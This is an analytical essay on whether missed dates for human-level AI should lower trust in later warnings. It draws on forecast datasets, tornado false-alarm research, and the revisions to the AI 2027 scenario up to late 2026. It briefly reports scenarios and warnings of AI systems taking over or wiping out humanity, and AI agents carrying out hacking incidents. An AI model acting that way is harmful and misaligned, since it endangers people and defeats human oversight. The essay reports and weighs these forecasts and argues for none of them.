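The effect of a missed date depends a great deal on what the listener believed at first. Someone who gave human-level AI a 10% chance of being possible would go up to 28% on hearing a speaker he trusted at 70%, and back down to 13% when the missed date cut his trust to 20%. He would have lost his only reason for raising his estimate, although it would look as though the missed date had convinced him that the idea was almost certainly wrong.

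### Arguments that a listener can check

A listener who can check an argument depends much less on the person who makes it. Shannon gave such an argument at the 1961 panel, in a passage that Muehlhauser quotes. Alan Turing had described a universal machine, which can imitate any other machine. A computer is universal in this sense, so if the human brain is a machine, a computer with enough memory can in principle imitate it exactly. Shannon added that the imitation may run much more slowly than the original, and that somebody first has to describe the brain in full detail, which nobody could do.

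Shannon's argument would be exactly as good if he had also wrongly promised a thinking computer by 1970, though one can dispute its premise that the brain is a machine or think its conditions can't be met. But a bare assertion rests only on the speaker's judgment, so it should lose as much credibility as the speaker does.

Most arguments rest partly on evidence that others can check and partly on the speaker's judgment. Other people could examine the programs that Simon described in 1957, but they had to rely on his judgment that much larger successes would soon follow. After 1967 listeners had good reason to discount that judgment, but not to doubt the programs. They might also wonder what Simon had left out, since even a valid argument can persuade by omitting opposing evidence.

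*How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To* (Armstrong and Sotala, 2012) suggests a test for forecasts by non-experts, whose authority should count for nothing. The reader imagines the same words coming from the Archbishop of Canterbury, Warren Buffett or the Unabomber. If the forecast then seems more or less convincing, the reader was responding to who made it.

### Have forecasts of human-level AI always come too early?

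When one speaker's predicted date proves wrong, people often lose trust in everyone who gives a date. Lighthill did this in 1972 when he weighed his correspondents' predictions against past failures. The popular form of the argument is that experts have always said AI was about twenty years away and have always been wrong.

Every forecast of human-level AI whose date had passed by 2012 was too early. Until human-level AI arrives, a forecast can only turn out too early or remain open. The same is true of forecasts of any event that hasn't happened yet, even one that will happen tomorrow. Armstrong and Sotala found 95 forecasts with dates, and only 15 had failed by the time they wrote.

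AI forecasts with known outcomes have erred in both directions. Levy was at first too pessimistic about chess, and Lighthill was too pessimistic about speech and handwriting. Every forecast of human-level AI whose date has passed was too early, but a listener should count these failures by the method above, as missed dates with some F attached, rather than treat them as a law about future forecasts.

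#### What the collected forecasts show

Armstrong and Sotala tested the idea that AI is always fifteen to twenty-five years away. Two researchers at MIRI, then called the Singularity Institute, had gathered 257 predictions about AI made since 1950. Armstrong took the 95 that gave a date and reduced each to a single year, using the midpoint if the forecaster gave a range. A survey counted as one forecast, at the median answer, so a survey of 67 computer scientists had the same weight as one journalist's prediction.

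The most common forecast was 16 to 25 years ahead. That range included 21 of the 62 forecasts that the paper classed as expert and 13 of the 33 it classed as non-expert. The 15 failed forecasts had a similar pattern. Armstrong and Sotala concluded that experts did no better than amateurs, and that recent forecasts might well contain the same errors as the old ones.

They also tested a more cynical theory, that forecasters expect AI to arrive just in time to save them from death. For 55 forecasts, they could estimate how long the forecaster would live. Only 12 of the predicted dates fell within five years of the forecaster's expected death, so the theory failed.

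The comparison between experts and amateurs came from a mistake. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, noticed that the published spreadsheet had no column for expertise. The column Armstrong and Sotala had used recorded how each forecaster reached the date. One possible entry, "expert authority", could describe either an expert who relied on intuition or an amateur who relied on experts. Brad Darrach, the journalist who wrote *Life*'s unreliable article on Shakey, therefore counted as an expert. Good and four other forecasters appeared in both groups. Armstrong and Sotala accepted the correction.

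Armstrong then sorted the forecasts again by what the forecasters did for a living. Grace printed the result:

| Group | Forecasts 10 to 25 years ahead | Forecasts more than 75 years ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers working on general AI | 54% | 8% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Everyone else | 13% | 50% |
| All forecasts | 36% | 22% |

Armstrong called the data "incredibly sparse", but the groups look different. Every group except the last still gave dates 10 to 25 years ahead more often than dates in any other range. Among the ordinary AI researchers, though, almost three quarters of the forecasts fell outside that range. The tendency is mild and doesn't support the popular claim that everybody always says twenty years.

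Even the tendency may reflect whose forecasts were collected. Muehlhauser examined a trimmed version of the same collection, containing 65 forecasts, and objected that too many came from one circle of futurists and one series of interviews. That objection applies to the full collection too. He advises against drawing strong conclusions from any pattern in the 65.

#### A better reason for distrust

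Research on expert judgment gives stronger grounds for doubting the dates than the tally of failed predictions does. Armstrong and Sotala's summary of this research says that experts do well when a task repeats, can be divided into parts, and soon shows them whether they were right. A forecast of human-level AI has almost none of these features. The machine would be the first of its kind, and someone who predicts it will arrive in thirty years may wait decades to learn how accurate the forecast was.

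Armstrong and Sotala distinguish between "grind", progress that comes from steady work and money, and insight, which requires a new idea. People can predict grind fairly well. Video games come out late, but seldom extremely late. Nobody can say when a mathematician will prove the Riemann hypothesis, a nineteenth-century conjecture about prime numbers, because nobody knows what idea the proof needs. Many AI forecasts extend a trend in computer speed to the point where machines match the brain. These forecasts treat AI as grind, and Armstrong and Sotala complain that the forecasters often don't show that no new idea is necessary.

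Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2014), in *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions*, added five case studies, including the Dartmouth proposal and Dreyfus's criticism. They found that experts were generally overconfident and that explicit models did better than expert judgment.

All this supports wider ranges of dates, but does not by itself support later ones. A forecaster who says 2045 and has no skill at such forecasts could be too early or too late. A reader who discards that date isn't justified in replacing it with "not in my lifetime", because that is also a forecast about timing, made under the same bad conditions.

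### Do forecasters gain from short dates?

Some critics go further and call short timelines a kind of scam, because the people who announce them benefit. A company that says it is close to human-level AI attracts investors. A research institute that warns of an approaching danger attracts donors and gets invited to advise governments. Winston's admission that researchers exaggerated when money was scarce is some evidence for this from inside the field.

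In Armstrong's second sorting, researchers working on general AI gave dates 10 to 25 years ahead twice as often as other AI researchers. That fits the charge of self-interest, since they have the most to gain from a belief that general AI is near. But the same figures would appear if everybody were sincere and the optimists had chosen to work on general AI, because a person who thinks it is a century away will probably work on something else.

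Researchers who remember an AI winter also have good reason to sound cautious, because they could lose funding and standing if the field disappoints again. A scientist with a reputation to protect risks little by saying that human-level AI is a long way off. And if Simon had wanted credit without the risk of embarrassment, ten years was a foolish choice, since he was 41 in 1957 and could expect to live to see the date.

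Suppose, though, that the charge is true of some speaker. If the listener again starts at even odds, but the unreliable speaker always says "possible" instead of guessing, the listener's belief comes to 0.72 instead of 0.78 at 70% trust, and to 0.54 at 20% trust. It still never drops below 0.5. Similarly, if a speaker with a motive to exaggerate would say "soon" whatever he knew, his saying it carries no information, and the listener should go back to what he thought before rather than conclude that AI is far away.

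### How people respond to false alarms

The best evidence of how people actually react to failed predictions comes from weather warnings. Researchers have long worried about a false-alarm effect, in which people respond less to warnings after earlier ones proved wrong. Tornado warnings in the United States suit this research because about three in four are false, meaning that no tornado is confirmed in the place and period they covered.

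#### Deaths and injuries

The largest reported effect is on casualties. *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties* (Simmons and Sutter, 2009) analysed American tornadoes from 1986 to 2004, comparing places with different false-alarm ratios (the share of warnings that no tornado followed) and holding other factors constant. Where the ratio was one standard deviation higher, a tornado killed 12% to 29% more people and injured 14% to 32% more. The effect appeared whichever areas and periods the paper used to calculate the ratio.

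If this is right, false alarms lead to deaths. But Simmons and Sutter did not observe how people responded to warnings. They inferred that people had ignored warnings from the higher number of people hurt. Places where forecasters struggle to predict tornadoes may also differ in other ways that make tornadoes deadlier.

#### What people did

For *Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect* (2015), Trainor, Nagele and colleagues telephoned households in counties that had just had a tornado or a tornado warning. Between 2008 and 2010 they completed 804 interviews about 17 events, each within a month of the event. People in counties with a higher false-alarm ratio were less likely to have done anything to protect themselves. The paper's coefficients imply that a ratio ten percentage points higher lowered the odds of taking any action by about 18%, and the odds of taking shelter rather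 than doing nothing by almost 40%.

An 18% fall in the odds is a modest change in probability. A person with an 80% chance of acting would instead have a 77% chance.

Respondents seemed to be reacting to false alarms that they had hardly noticed. Almost 65% rated the frequency of false alarms in their area at 1 or 2 on a ten-point scale, although in most of these areas more than half the warnings had been false. The actual false alarm ratio did not predict the perceived ratio, which in turn did not predict what people did. It is hard to see how false alarms could make people lose faith in warnings if they don't think the false alarms happened.

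The result may have another explanation. Trainor and colleagues averaged each county's ratio over three years, including the year of the event. A real tornado would therefore have lowered its county's ratio, and residents might have taken shelter because they could see or hear the storm. The result is also less certain than its p-value of 0.003 suggests, because there were only 17 events, so the 804 people shared at most 17 values of the ratio. The response rate was 11%. Trainor and colleagues urge "significant caution" and note that most earlier research on hazards had found no false-alarm effect.

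A larger study then did not find a cry-wolf effect. Lim, Liu and Egnoto (2019), in *Cry Wolf Effect?*, combined four online surveys of 4,162 people in the southeastern United States from the summer of 2016 with the false-alarm ratio of each person's county over the previous five years. The ratio did not predict whether people took protective action. People who thought false alarms were more common were more likely to act, the opposite of a cry-wolf effect.

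This result has weaknesses too. False alarm ratios in the region averaged about 87%, and around 30% of participants lived in counties where every warning had been false. A county with only a few warnings in five years can easily reach 100% by chance, so the ratio is a noisy measure of what people experienced, and such noise tends to hide a real effect. Still, the study had five times as many participants as the telephone survey, and the two are best cited together.

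#### Experiments

Experiments avoid the problem that counties differ in many ways at once. In *The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather‐Related Decision Making* (LeClerc and Joslyn, 2015), participants decided over a series of trials whether to salt a town's roads against ice. They saw a forecast of the overnight low temperature and advice from a computer aid, which sometimes recommended salting when no ice came.

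According to InsuranceNewsNet's *Bad Weather Warnings Most Effective If Probability Included, New Research Suggests*, the 354 participants showed a significant, moderate cry-wolf effect. Lim and colleagues, however, cite the experiment as evidence against such an effect, because lowering the false-alarm rate did not significantly change how often people followed the advice. Both descriptions could be correct if only large differences in the rate matter. Participants were also more willing to follow warnings that included a probability.

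A second experiment, *Cry Wolf or Equivocate?*, used a game in which players decided whether to pay for protection against a possible loss. Flatly recommending precautions worked less well than giving players probabilities, because the false certainty of the recommendations made them more prone to the cry-wolf effect. This is relevant to the founders' forecasts because Simon and Minsky usually stated theirs flatly.

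The studies make a modest false-alarm effect likely but not certain. The experiments are the best evidence that false alarms can cause people to respond less. Survey results are mixed on whether this happens with tornadoes, and no study found that people stopped listening altogether.

#### Is the effect a mistake?

People who respond less to warnings when false alarms are more common are being sensible up to a point, although the comparison with the boy who cried wolf suggests they are foolish. If the false-alarm ratio in a county rises from 70% to 80%, the chance that a tornado follows a given warning falls by a third, from 30% to 20%. Some people who would find it hard to stop and take shelter, such as nurses in the middle of a shift, could reasonably act on a 30% chance but ignore a 20% one.

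For most people, a 20% chance of a tornado is reason enough to spend a few minutes in the basement. A warning that is usually false can still be worth following if the precaution is easy and the danger is great. People who give up such precautions because of false alarms are making a mistake, but the forecaster may not have made one by issuing the warnings, because the only way to avoid false alarms completely is to issue no warnings and miss real tornadoes. Missed tornadoes also lower trust in the National Weather Service, according to other research that Lim and colleagues review.

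### How far the comparison with AI goes

A false tornado alarm can make people doubt the forecaster, or doubt that a tornado is coming today, but it can't reasonably make them doubt that tornadoes are possible, because everyone knows they exist. But people disputed whether human-level AI was possible. The weather studies are therefore some evidence about whether missed dates make people ignore the next date, but not about whether missed dates make people think human-level AI is impossible, which is the stronger claim in the popular account.

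The two kinds of warning also differ in how often people hear them and how soon they learn the outcome. A participant in the salting experiment found out after every trial whether the advice had been right, and a family in Oklahoma may hear several warnings in one spring. Someone who heard Simon's forecast had to wait 20 years to see it fail, and by then might have forgotten who made it. People see fewer long-range forecasts fail, which might weaken the effect. But people also repeat famous failed forecasts for decades to others who never heard the original, which doesn't happen with tornado warnings.

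Tornado warnings come from one official agency, so people know whose record they are judging, whereas AI forecasts come from professors, companies, journalists and novelists. A listener may blame all of them for the errors of a few, or may decide that today's forecasters are different people with different methods. We can't tell from the weather research which reaction is more common.

The size of the precaution also matters. Sheltering takes a few minutes, and salting a road costs a little money, but someone who takes a short AI timeline seriously might change career, and a government might regulate an industry. When the precaution is large, a small loss of trust is more likely to change the decision, so the effect on behaviour could be larger than in any of these studies.

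Unlike a tornado forecast, a warning about AI can also change the event it predicts. If a government restricts a dangerous system and nothing bad happens, the warning may look like a false alarm even though it was correct. Likewise, if people slow the research because of a predicted date, the date may look wrong even though it would have been right without the slowdown.

Nobody seems to have run an experiment that tests this directly. Researchers could show one group a forecast of human-level AI whose date had passed and another group a forecast whose date was still open, then ask both groups whether such a machine is possible and, separately, when they expect it. If the failed forecast changed only the expected date, listeners would be responding roughly as the arithmetic implies they should. If it greatly reduced belief that the machine is possible, that would be the first direct evidence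 for the popular account.

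## Have recent short-timeline warnings lost credibility?

Nobody has run that experiment, but a recent case resembles it. In April 2025 five authors published a scenario in which AI overtakes humanity during 2027. That November they said they had moved their dates later, and critics declared the scenario dead. A year afterwards they moved their dates back to 2027. Their audience could therefore react to the same forecast twice, first when it seemed to have failed and then when it seemed to be coming true.

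People who warned of short timelines lost credibility with at least one White House adviser in late 2025, and some commentators felt vindicated. But by December 2026 the heads of several AI companies had backed a slowdown, and the defence press was reporting that superintelligence might arrive within a year.

### What AI 2027 predicted

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) described in detail how AI might develop from 2025 onwards. The lead author, Daniel Kokotajlo, had worked at OpenAI. According to eWeek's *How AI Progression May Be Buying Humanity Time* (2026), he owed much of his credibility to a 2021 blog post in which he anticipated the chatbot boom.

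In the scenario, an AI company automates its programming, and the automated programmers speed up its research, causing Good's intelligence explosion. The company goes from automated coding to superintelligence, AI far more capable than any person, during 2027. The scenario has one ending in which the race continues and AI wipes out humanity, and another in which people slow down and survive.

In a note added to the website on 22 November 2025, the authors explain that 2027, the year in the title, was their single most likely year for arrival. Their medians, the dates by which they thought the chance of arrival was 50%, were "somewhat longer". The most likely year and the median can easily differ. If a forecaster gives a 5% chance to the years before 2027, 20% to 2027, 15% to 2028 and 12% to 2029, her most likely year is 2027, but the total doesn't pass 50% until 2029.

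In an online exchange, a critic said that when *AI 2027* was published, Kokotajlo's median forecast was 2028 and his co-author Eli Lifland's was 2031. Lifland did not dispute these figures. He explained that Kokotajlo's median was 2027 when they started writing, and that it moved to 2028 when the draft was nearly finished and would have taken a lot of work to change. In a podcast interview, AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), he said they had wanted the story to be as plausible as its level of detail allowed. So both men thought the AI they were forecasting would probably arrive after 2027, which few people would guess from the title.

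The authors also published a model to support their dates. It relied partly on measurements by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems to estimate the length of the tasks they can complete, measured by the time a skilled person would need. Lifland gave a 45% chance that this length was growing faster than exponentially, with each doubling taking less time than the one before. This assumption greatly affects the dates, because if the first doubling takes six months and each later one takes 10% less time, any number of doublings will fit into five years.

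A 2025 version of the model gave a 25% to 40% chance of superhuman coders, AI systems that outperform the best human programmers, by the end of 2027. Lifland said someone very confident that growth was not faster than exponential would get a much lower figure, though still above 10%. Critics objected that hardly any data supported the assumption of faster-than-exponential growth. Lifland agreed that more data would be good but thought nobody could yet get it for all the factors that mattered.

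These percentages also determine how much a failed forecast should count. Suppose someone thinks superhuman coders are 80% likely to be possible and, if possible, 25% to 40% likely to arrive by the end of 2027. If 2027 ends without them, his confidence that they are possible should fall only to between 71% and 75%.

### Amodei's forecast for late 2026 or early 2027

Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, wrote in an October 2024 essay that "powerful AI" could arrive as early as 2026, though it might take much longer. In March 2025 Anthropic told the White House that it expected such systems in late 2026 or early 2027. It said they would match or exceed Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines and work by themselves on tasks lasting hours, days or even weeks. Anthropic gave no probability for the date.

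In December 2026 this forecast was still open, and the evidence for it was strongest in mathematics. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reported in late November that Claude and Levent Alpoge had proved the Riemann hypothesis, which Armstrong and Sotala had used as an example of a problem where nobody could predict when it would be solved. He wrote in *AI #196* that Anthropic then used Claude to shorten the computer-checkable proof from 17.4 million lines to 76,000. If the proof stands, Claude has helped produce a mathematical result that would impress any prizewinner.

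Other work still depended on people. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that independent investigators who studied Anthropic that autumn found that human researchers remained in control and used AI mostly as an assistant. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish agreed with many of their findings. In a statement reprinted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he cited their conclusion that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to training a model on its own. Zvi also found AI "remarkably bad" at writing, another field with a Nobel Prize.

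Amodei's forecast therefore looks nearly right for mathematics and premature for "most disciplines", though it still has a few months left. Some people have already forgotten that he gave a date. TechRadar's *Quote of the day by Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei*, from December 2026, presents the 2024 essay as evidence that he thought such AI was far off.

### The dates moved later, then earlier

OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, had compared the model to an expert with a doctorate, but many users found it only a modest improvement. Commentators took their disappointment as a sign that progress was slowing. The same month, David Sacks, then the White House's leading AI adviser, wrote that the "doomer narratives" of a rapid take-off had been wrong.

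In November, Kokotajlo acknowledged that things were going "somewhat slower" than in the scenario. By January, eWeek reported that he and his colleagues expected autonomous AI research in the early 2030s and superintelligence around 2034.

Gary Marcus called the scenario "a work of fiction" when it came out. He later wrote in *The AI 2027 doomsday scenario has officially been postponed* that the United States had built its national policy around a fantasy. He also reported that Sriram Krishnan, a senior White House policy adviser, was angry because he felt misled.

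Krishnan had some reason to complain if he had taken the title as the authors' central forecast. But nobody had yet missed a date, since 2027 was still more than 13 months away when Marcus declared that human-level AI wasn't coming that year. The authors had changed their minds, which is evidence of what they believed, but only indirect evidence of what would happen. Marcus added that human-level AI would not arrive in Donald Trump's second term, which is also a timing claim and can't be confirmed until January 2029.

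#### How the scenario compared with events

In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, published in February, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) compared the AI 2027 scenario's numerical predictions for 2025 with what had happened. They gave each one a pace, which was 1 if events had kept up with the scenario and 0.5 if they had moved half as fast. The overall pace was about 0.65, and most of the qualitative predictions were on schedule. In July they raised the overall pace to about 0.75 after more data came in.

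The authors graded their own predictions, and the result depends on how they averaged the scores. They preferred to average over categories of prediction, but averaging over individual predictions gave a mean of 0.75 and a median of 0.84 in February. Even at 0.65, events took only about one and a half times as long as the scenario had allowed, whereas chess took four times as long as Simon and Newell had allowed.

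The forecasts had begun to move earlier by then. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), published in April by the authors' organisation, the AI Futures Project, reported that Kokotajlo's median for an "automated coder" had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's by a similar amount. The organisation defines an automated coder as AI so useful for programming that a company would rather lay off all its software engineers than give it up. In August it reported slightly shorter timelines again and somewhat more confidence in them.

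#### METR's report on Anthropic

On 5 November 2026 METR published the results of an 11-week study of whether AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. Its researchers reviewed test scores for released and unreleased models, looked at staffing and computing power, and interviewed about 15 employees. According to the Indian Express, the main finding was that Anthropic's models had improved on a combined index of tests 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to help from AI.

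If the pace has risen by 0.9 and AI accounts for 80% of the rise, AI has made progress about 1.7 times as fast. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) took the same figure from the report and calculated that it put the real world five months ahead of AI 2027. They all now expected a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027 unless somebody deliberately slowed progress. By this they meant that a company would choose automated researchers alone over a team of the world's best human researchers without AI. They also gave a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would exist before 2028. They defined this AI as better than top experts at virtually all tasks, so it would be well beyond human-level AI.

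| When | Whose forecast | What would arrive | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | Kokotajlo; Lifland | Human-level AI or beyond | Medians of 2028 and 2031; 2027 the most likely year |
| January 2026, as eWeek reported it | AI 2027's authors | Superintelligence | About 2034 |
| Before April 2026 | Kokotajlo | Automated coder | Median of late 2029 |
| April 2026 | Kokotajlo | Automated coder | Median of mid-2028 |
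| August 2026 | Kokotajlo | Superhuman AI researcher | 50% chance before 2029 |
| November 2026 | All the authors of the update | Superhuman AI researcher | Probably 2027 |

The table mixes several milestones, so it exaggerates some of the changes. But Lifland's own median for a superhuman AI researcher moved from about 2030 to 2027 in November, according to Zvi's *Quickly, There's No Time*. That three-year change was largely due to one report, so the forecast is not precise.

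The November forecast also has a weakness in its method. Lifland and colleagues took the many possible futures produced by their existing model and kept only those in which AI was speeding up progress by 1.7 times in November 2026. Before the report, even Kokotajlo's version of the model had given less than a 4% chance of such a speed-up by that month. In the futures they kept, the superhuman researcher typically arrived in February 2027. That estimate therefore comes from a small and unusual part of a model that had just been badly wrong. Lifland and colleagues also tried simpler methods, such as extending recent trends in a straight line, and most of these gave dates from mid-2027 to mid-2028.

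METR's estimate is also uncertain. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, points out that it ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how the tests are analysed, and falls to 1.4 when models from other companies are included. With 1.4 and the same 80%, AI would have sped up progress by a factor of only about 1.3. Much of the evidence also comes from tasks with clear answers, which are easier for AI than most real work.

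Zvi agreed that the forecasts should move earlier, but put the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%. He worried that some people were treating superintelligence in 2027 as the expected outcome when it was only a possibility.

### Have the warners cried wolf?

People accused AI safety advocates of crying wolf well before AI 2027 revised its dates. Kevin Roose, a New York Times columnist, said at a conference in December 2024 that audiences were starting to discount the warnings because companies kept releasing new systems and the world did not end.

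Defenders of the warners reply that hardly anyone predicted a catastrophe for a date that has passed. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks who warns about AI, said in 2023 that machines smarter than people would emerge in 5 to 20 years. That range doesn't end until 2043, yet people have accused him of a false alarm. Around the same time as Roose's remark, an appeal on Twitter for specific, failed predictions of AI catastrophe turned up none that clearly qualified. The appeal reached fewer than 10,000 people, many of them sympathetic to the warners, so the search wasn't thorough. Still, critics would have been glad to supply a good example, and they seldom give one when they make the accusation.

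The appeal did turn up some badly judged proposals. In 2023 a nonprofit called The Future Society proposed strict requirements for models trained with between 10^23 and 10^26 calculations, arguing that such models might pose an existential risk if seriously misaligned. Some models above the lower limit were already in public use. Proposing to regulate something is not the same as forecasting that it will cause a disaster, but a reader who sees "existential risk" applied to models that turn out to be harmless may reasonably take the next such warning less seriously.

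Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, has come closer than most to predicting a date for an AI catastrophe. In 2017 he made an even-odds bet with the economist Bryan Caplan that AI would kill everyone by 1 January 2030, a deadline that has not yet passed.

Failed forecasts of what AI would be able to do are much easier to find. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026), a small website that tracks well-known predictions, had settled five of its 11 by September 2026 and marked four as missed:

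- Hinton expected AI to make radiologists obsolete.
- Amodei expected AI to be writing 90% of code by 2025.
- Altman expected AI agents to join the workforce in 2025.
- Elon Musk expected AI to be smarter than any human by the end of 2025.

The fifth forecast, that AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, came true. The site selects the most attention-grabbing predictions, which are probably worse than average, so its score doesn't measure how good AI forecasts are in general. But all four men who missed their dates have also warned about the dangers of AI. A listener who has heard both kinds of claim from Musk may understandably remember the missed date when he hears the warning.

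Roose's complaint is therefore slightly misdirected. There is little evidence that warners keep announcing disasters that don't happen, and more that prominent people, some of them warners, expect new capabilities too soon. As with tornado warnings, missed predictions could make people respond somewhat less to the next predicted date.

### Did the warnings encourage a race?

In *How AGI-is-nigh doomers own-goaled humanity*, Marcus makes the more serious accusation that people who said human-level AI was near, and wanted to slow it down, sped it up instead. He says their warnings gave free publicity to the AI companies, which raised huge sums by promising a machine they had not built. The warnings also, in his view, helped persuade the White House that AI models were critical to the nation's survival. He connects this with a dispute in which Amodei refused to let the US military use Claude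 for mass surveillance or for autonomous drones without human control. Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, then signed a contract with OpenAI.

The mechanism is plausible because a government that hears AI will decide the balance of power and arrive in two years has an obvious reason to want it first. According to Marcus, Vice President JD Vance had mentioned AI 2027 by name, and many of the scenario's talking points had turned up in Washington.

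It is much harder to show that the warnings made a difference. The companies were saying the same thing about themselves, with far larger audiences and budgets, and officials were already worried about China. Marcus cites no decision that would have gone the other way without the warnings. His argument also depends partly on his view that the short timelines were wrong. If human-level AI was a few years away, governments would soon have found out from the products.

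The warners claim that very capable AI is near and that it is dangerous, and Marcus's account does show that they can be credible on one claim and not the other. Belief in the first claim without the second produces a race among officials. Marcus fears that the warners have made such a race more likely, and that people will ignore them when human-level AI does arrive. But these two effects would have to occur in different people or at different times, because someone who no longer believes the dates has less reason to race.

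### Forecasts that were too slow

Sceptics have made equally embarrassing mistakes. In 2015 the journalist Dylan Matthews attended a conference of effective altruists, people who try to work out how to do the most good, and was dismayed at how much they talked about AI. He complained in Vox that speculation about a technology that did not exist was distracting them from the world's poorest people. In *The AI people have been right a lot*, Matthews (2026) says it is now extremely obvious that he was wrong.

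He had assumed that if AI were so important, mainstream computer scientists, banks and insurers would be preparing for it. They weren't, which he took as evidence that it wasn't. He also distrusted any argument that required several leaps of imagination. He now thinks those groups were bad at predicting or had little interest in trying.

Matthews trusts this community's forecasts much more than he used to, largely because of its recent record on short-range forecasts. At the end of 2024, two of its members, Ajeya Cotra and Peter Wildeford, predicted the events of 2025 very accurately, though they greatly underestimated how much AI companies would earn. In 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, projected $520 billion of investment in AI infrastructure for 2026, and Matthews puts the likely total at $650 billion to $700 billion.

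Matthews is not a neutral judge, since he now works for Open Philanthropy (since renamed), which has funded much of this community. His examples are mostly forecasts a year or two ahead, which are weaker evidence about dates for superintelligence. But he admitted a public mistake, which was somewhat embarrassing, and he still doubts predictions such as 30% annual economic growth.

In 2020 Cotra, then a researcher at Open Philanthropy, estimated in a report that there was an even chance of transformative AI by 2050. She defined this as software with at least as large an impact as the Industrial Revolution, enough to make the world economy grow about ten times as fast. Yudkowsky told her at the time that her premises were clearly false and that, if she insisted on his saying whether her date was too early or too late, it was too late. In 2025 he complained publicly that Open Philanthropy had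 promoted such long timelines and had let them influence its grants.

People who had worked with Open Philanthropy disputed this. They said many of its staff privately expected AI sooner and directed much of the safety funding at that possibility. They also pointed out that Cotra had predicted in her report that AI training runs would cost $1 billion by 2025. Her forecast was much higher than that of superforecasters, people with excellent records in forecasting tournaments. In 2022, a group of them expected the largest run of 2024 to cost $35 million, and did not expect one to reach even $300 million until 2050.

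Nobody can yet settle whether Cotra's forecast of 2050 was too late, because transformative AI, as she defines it, hasn't arrived. Her critics are judging her old forecast by today's forecasts. The superforecasters' error can already be confirmed, because it was about spending, and companies have since spent the money.

Experts were still underestimating AI progress in 2026. Zvi notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration, and that Ryan Greenblatt, a safety researcher, had expected AI to speed up progress by only 1.15 to 1.3 times that year. Lifland and colleagues, whom critics had mocked for their short timelines, were also surprised that AI progressed faster than they expected.

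### Were people still listening in late 2026?

The best evidence would be a poll that asked the same people in 2025 and 2026 how much they trusted warnings about AI, but nobody seems to have published one. The statements and actions of powerful people are less direct evidence.

In 2026 AI agents were responsible for several widely reported hacking incidents. In September Amodei called on the leading companies to slow down together. The Indian Express reports that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Musk's SpaceXAI supported him, while Trump and Jensen Huang, the head of chip-maker Nvidia, disagreed. Trump's administration encouraged the companies to police themselves on safety. In December Amodei published a second essay. According to Zvi in *AI #197*, it set out five things that AI legislation should include.

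Anthropic had not slowed down when Amodei appealed for a slowdown. METR, which was studying the company at the time, found it was improving its models at about twice the earlier rate. But while a sceptic three years earlier could have dismissed calls to slow down as the worry of people outside the industry, a sceptic in 2026 would have had to explain why competing companies agreed on the idea.

Short timelines also reached new audiences. Paul Christiano, a well-known safety researcher, warned in November that AI systems could take over within 6 to 12 months. *'I was seriously wrong'* (Croxton, 2026), published in the military trade outlet Defense One, reported that experts thought superintelligence might arrive as soon as the next year. Zvi's newsletter described senators calling for action on AI and more people joining the cause, but he supports that cause and may notice its successes more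 than its failures.

Trump's position matches the combination that Marcus feared. According to TechRadar, the president urges people to say "superintelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". Somebody who insists on that word has not concluded that such machines are impossible, or even distant. He opposes the slowdown for other reasons, and the revised dates of 2025 may have played no part. TechRadar's writer suspected that talk of human-level AI was premature, but his doubts came from the AI companies' shaky finances as well as the limits of the technology.

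Anthropic and OpenAI had been saying for months that AI was speeding up their research, but many forecasters changed their predicted dates only when outsiders at METR confirmed it. Zvi asked, with some irritation, why they had needed "three people from METR" to believe it. But it was reasonable to discount the companies' claims about their own progress, because they had investors to attract.

The forecasters still had to take a lot on trust. In its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR disclosed that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. McCandlish defended the redactions, saying the details were commercially sensitive and could help other companies go faster, but he accepted that they made METR's work harder to check. If the acceleration turns out to be smaller than METR thought, METR and the people who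 relied on it will lose credibility.

Forecasters who warn of short timelines now have more credibility at stake than they had in November 2025. Suppose a listener who is 80% sure that AI could automate all white-collar work adopts their new odds of 35% to 65% that it will do so before 2028. If 2027 ends without it, his confidence should fall to 72% at the lower odds or 58% at the higher, a larger drop than AI 2027's original odds would have justified. The calculation holds only if development continues at full speed, and the same forecasters are calling for a pause.

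## How can advocates of short timelines limit the cost of being wrong?

The forecasters who gave odds of 35% to 65% for 2027 may soon be in the position Simon and Newell were in by November 1967, when a famous date had passed without the machine they predicted. Both groups attached a date to a claim about what machines can do, so an audience could reject the claim because the date was wrong. But the founders of AI promised benefits and asked for money, and their sponsors got less for that money when a promise failed. Most AI safety advocates warn of harm and ask for caution. If they get the date wrong, people may have paid for precautions too early or gone without useful technology for a while.

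People who warn about AI may also find it harder than AI researchers do to win back a lost audience. British sponsors who had turned away from AI in the 1970s funded it again in the 1980s, when expert systems seemed to work. Those warning of a danger have no comparable evidence to show until someone is harmed.

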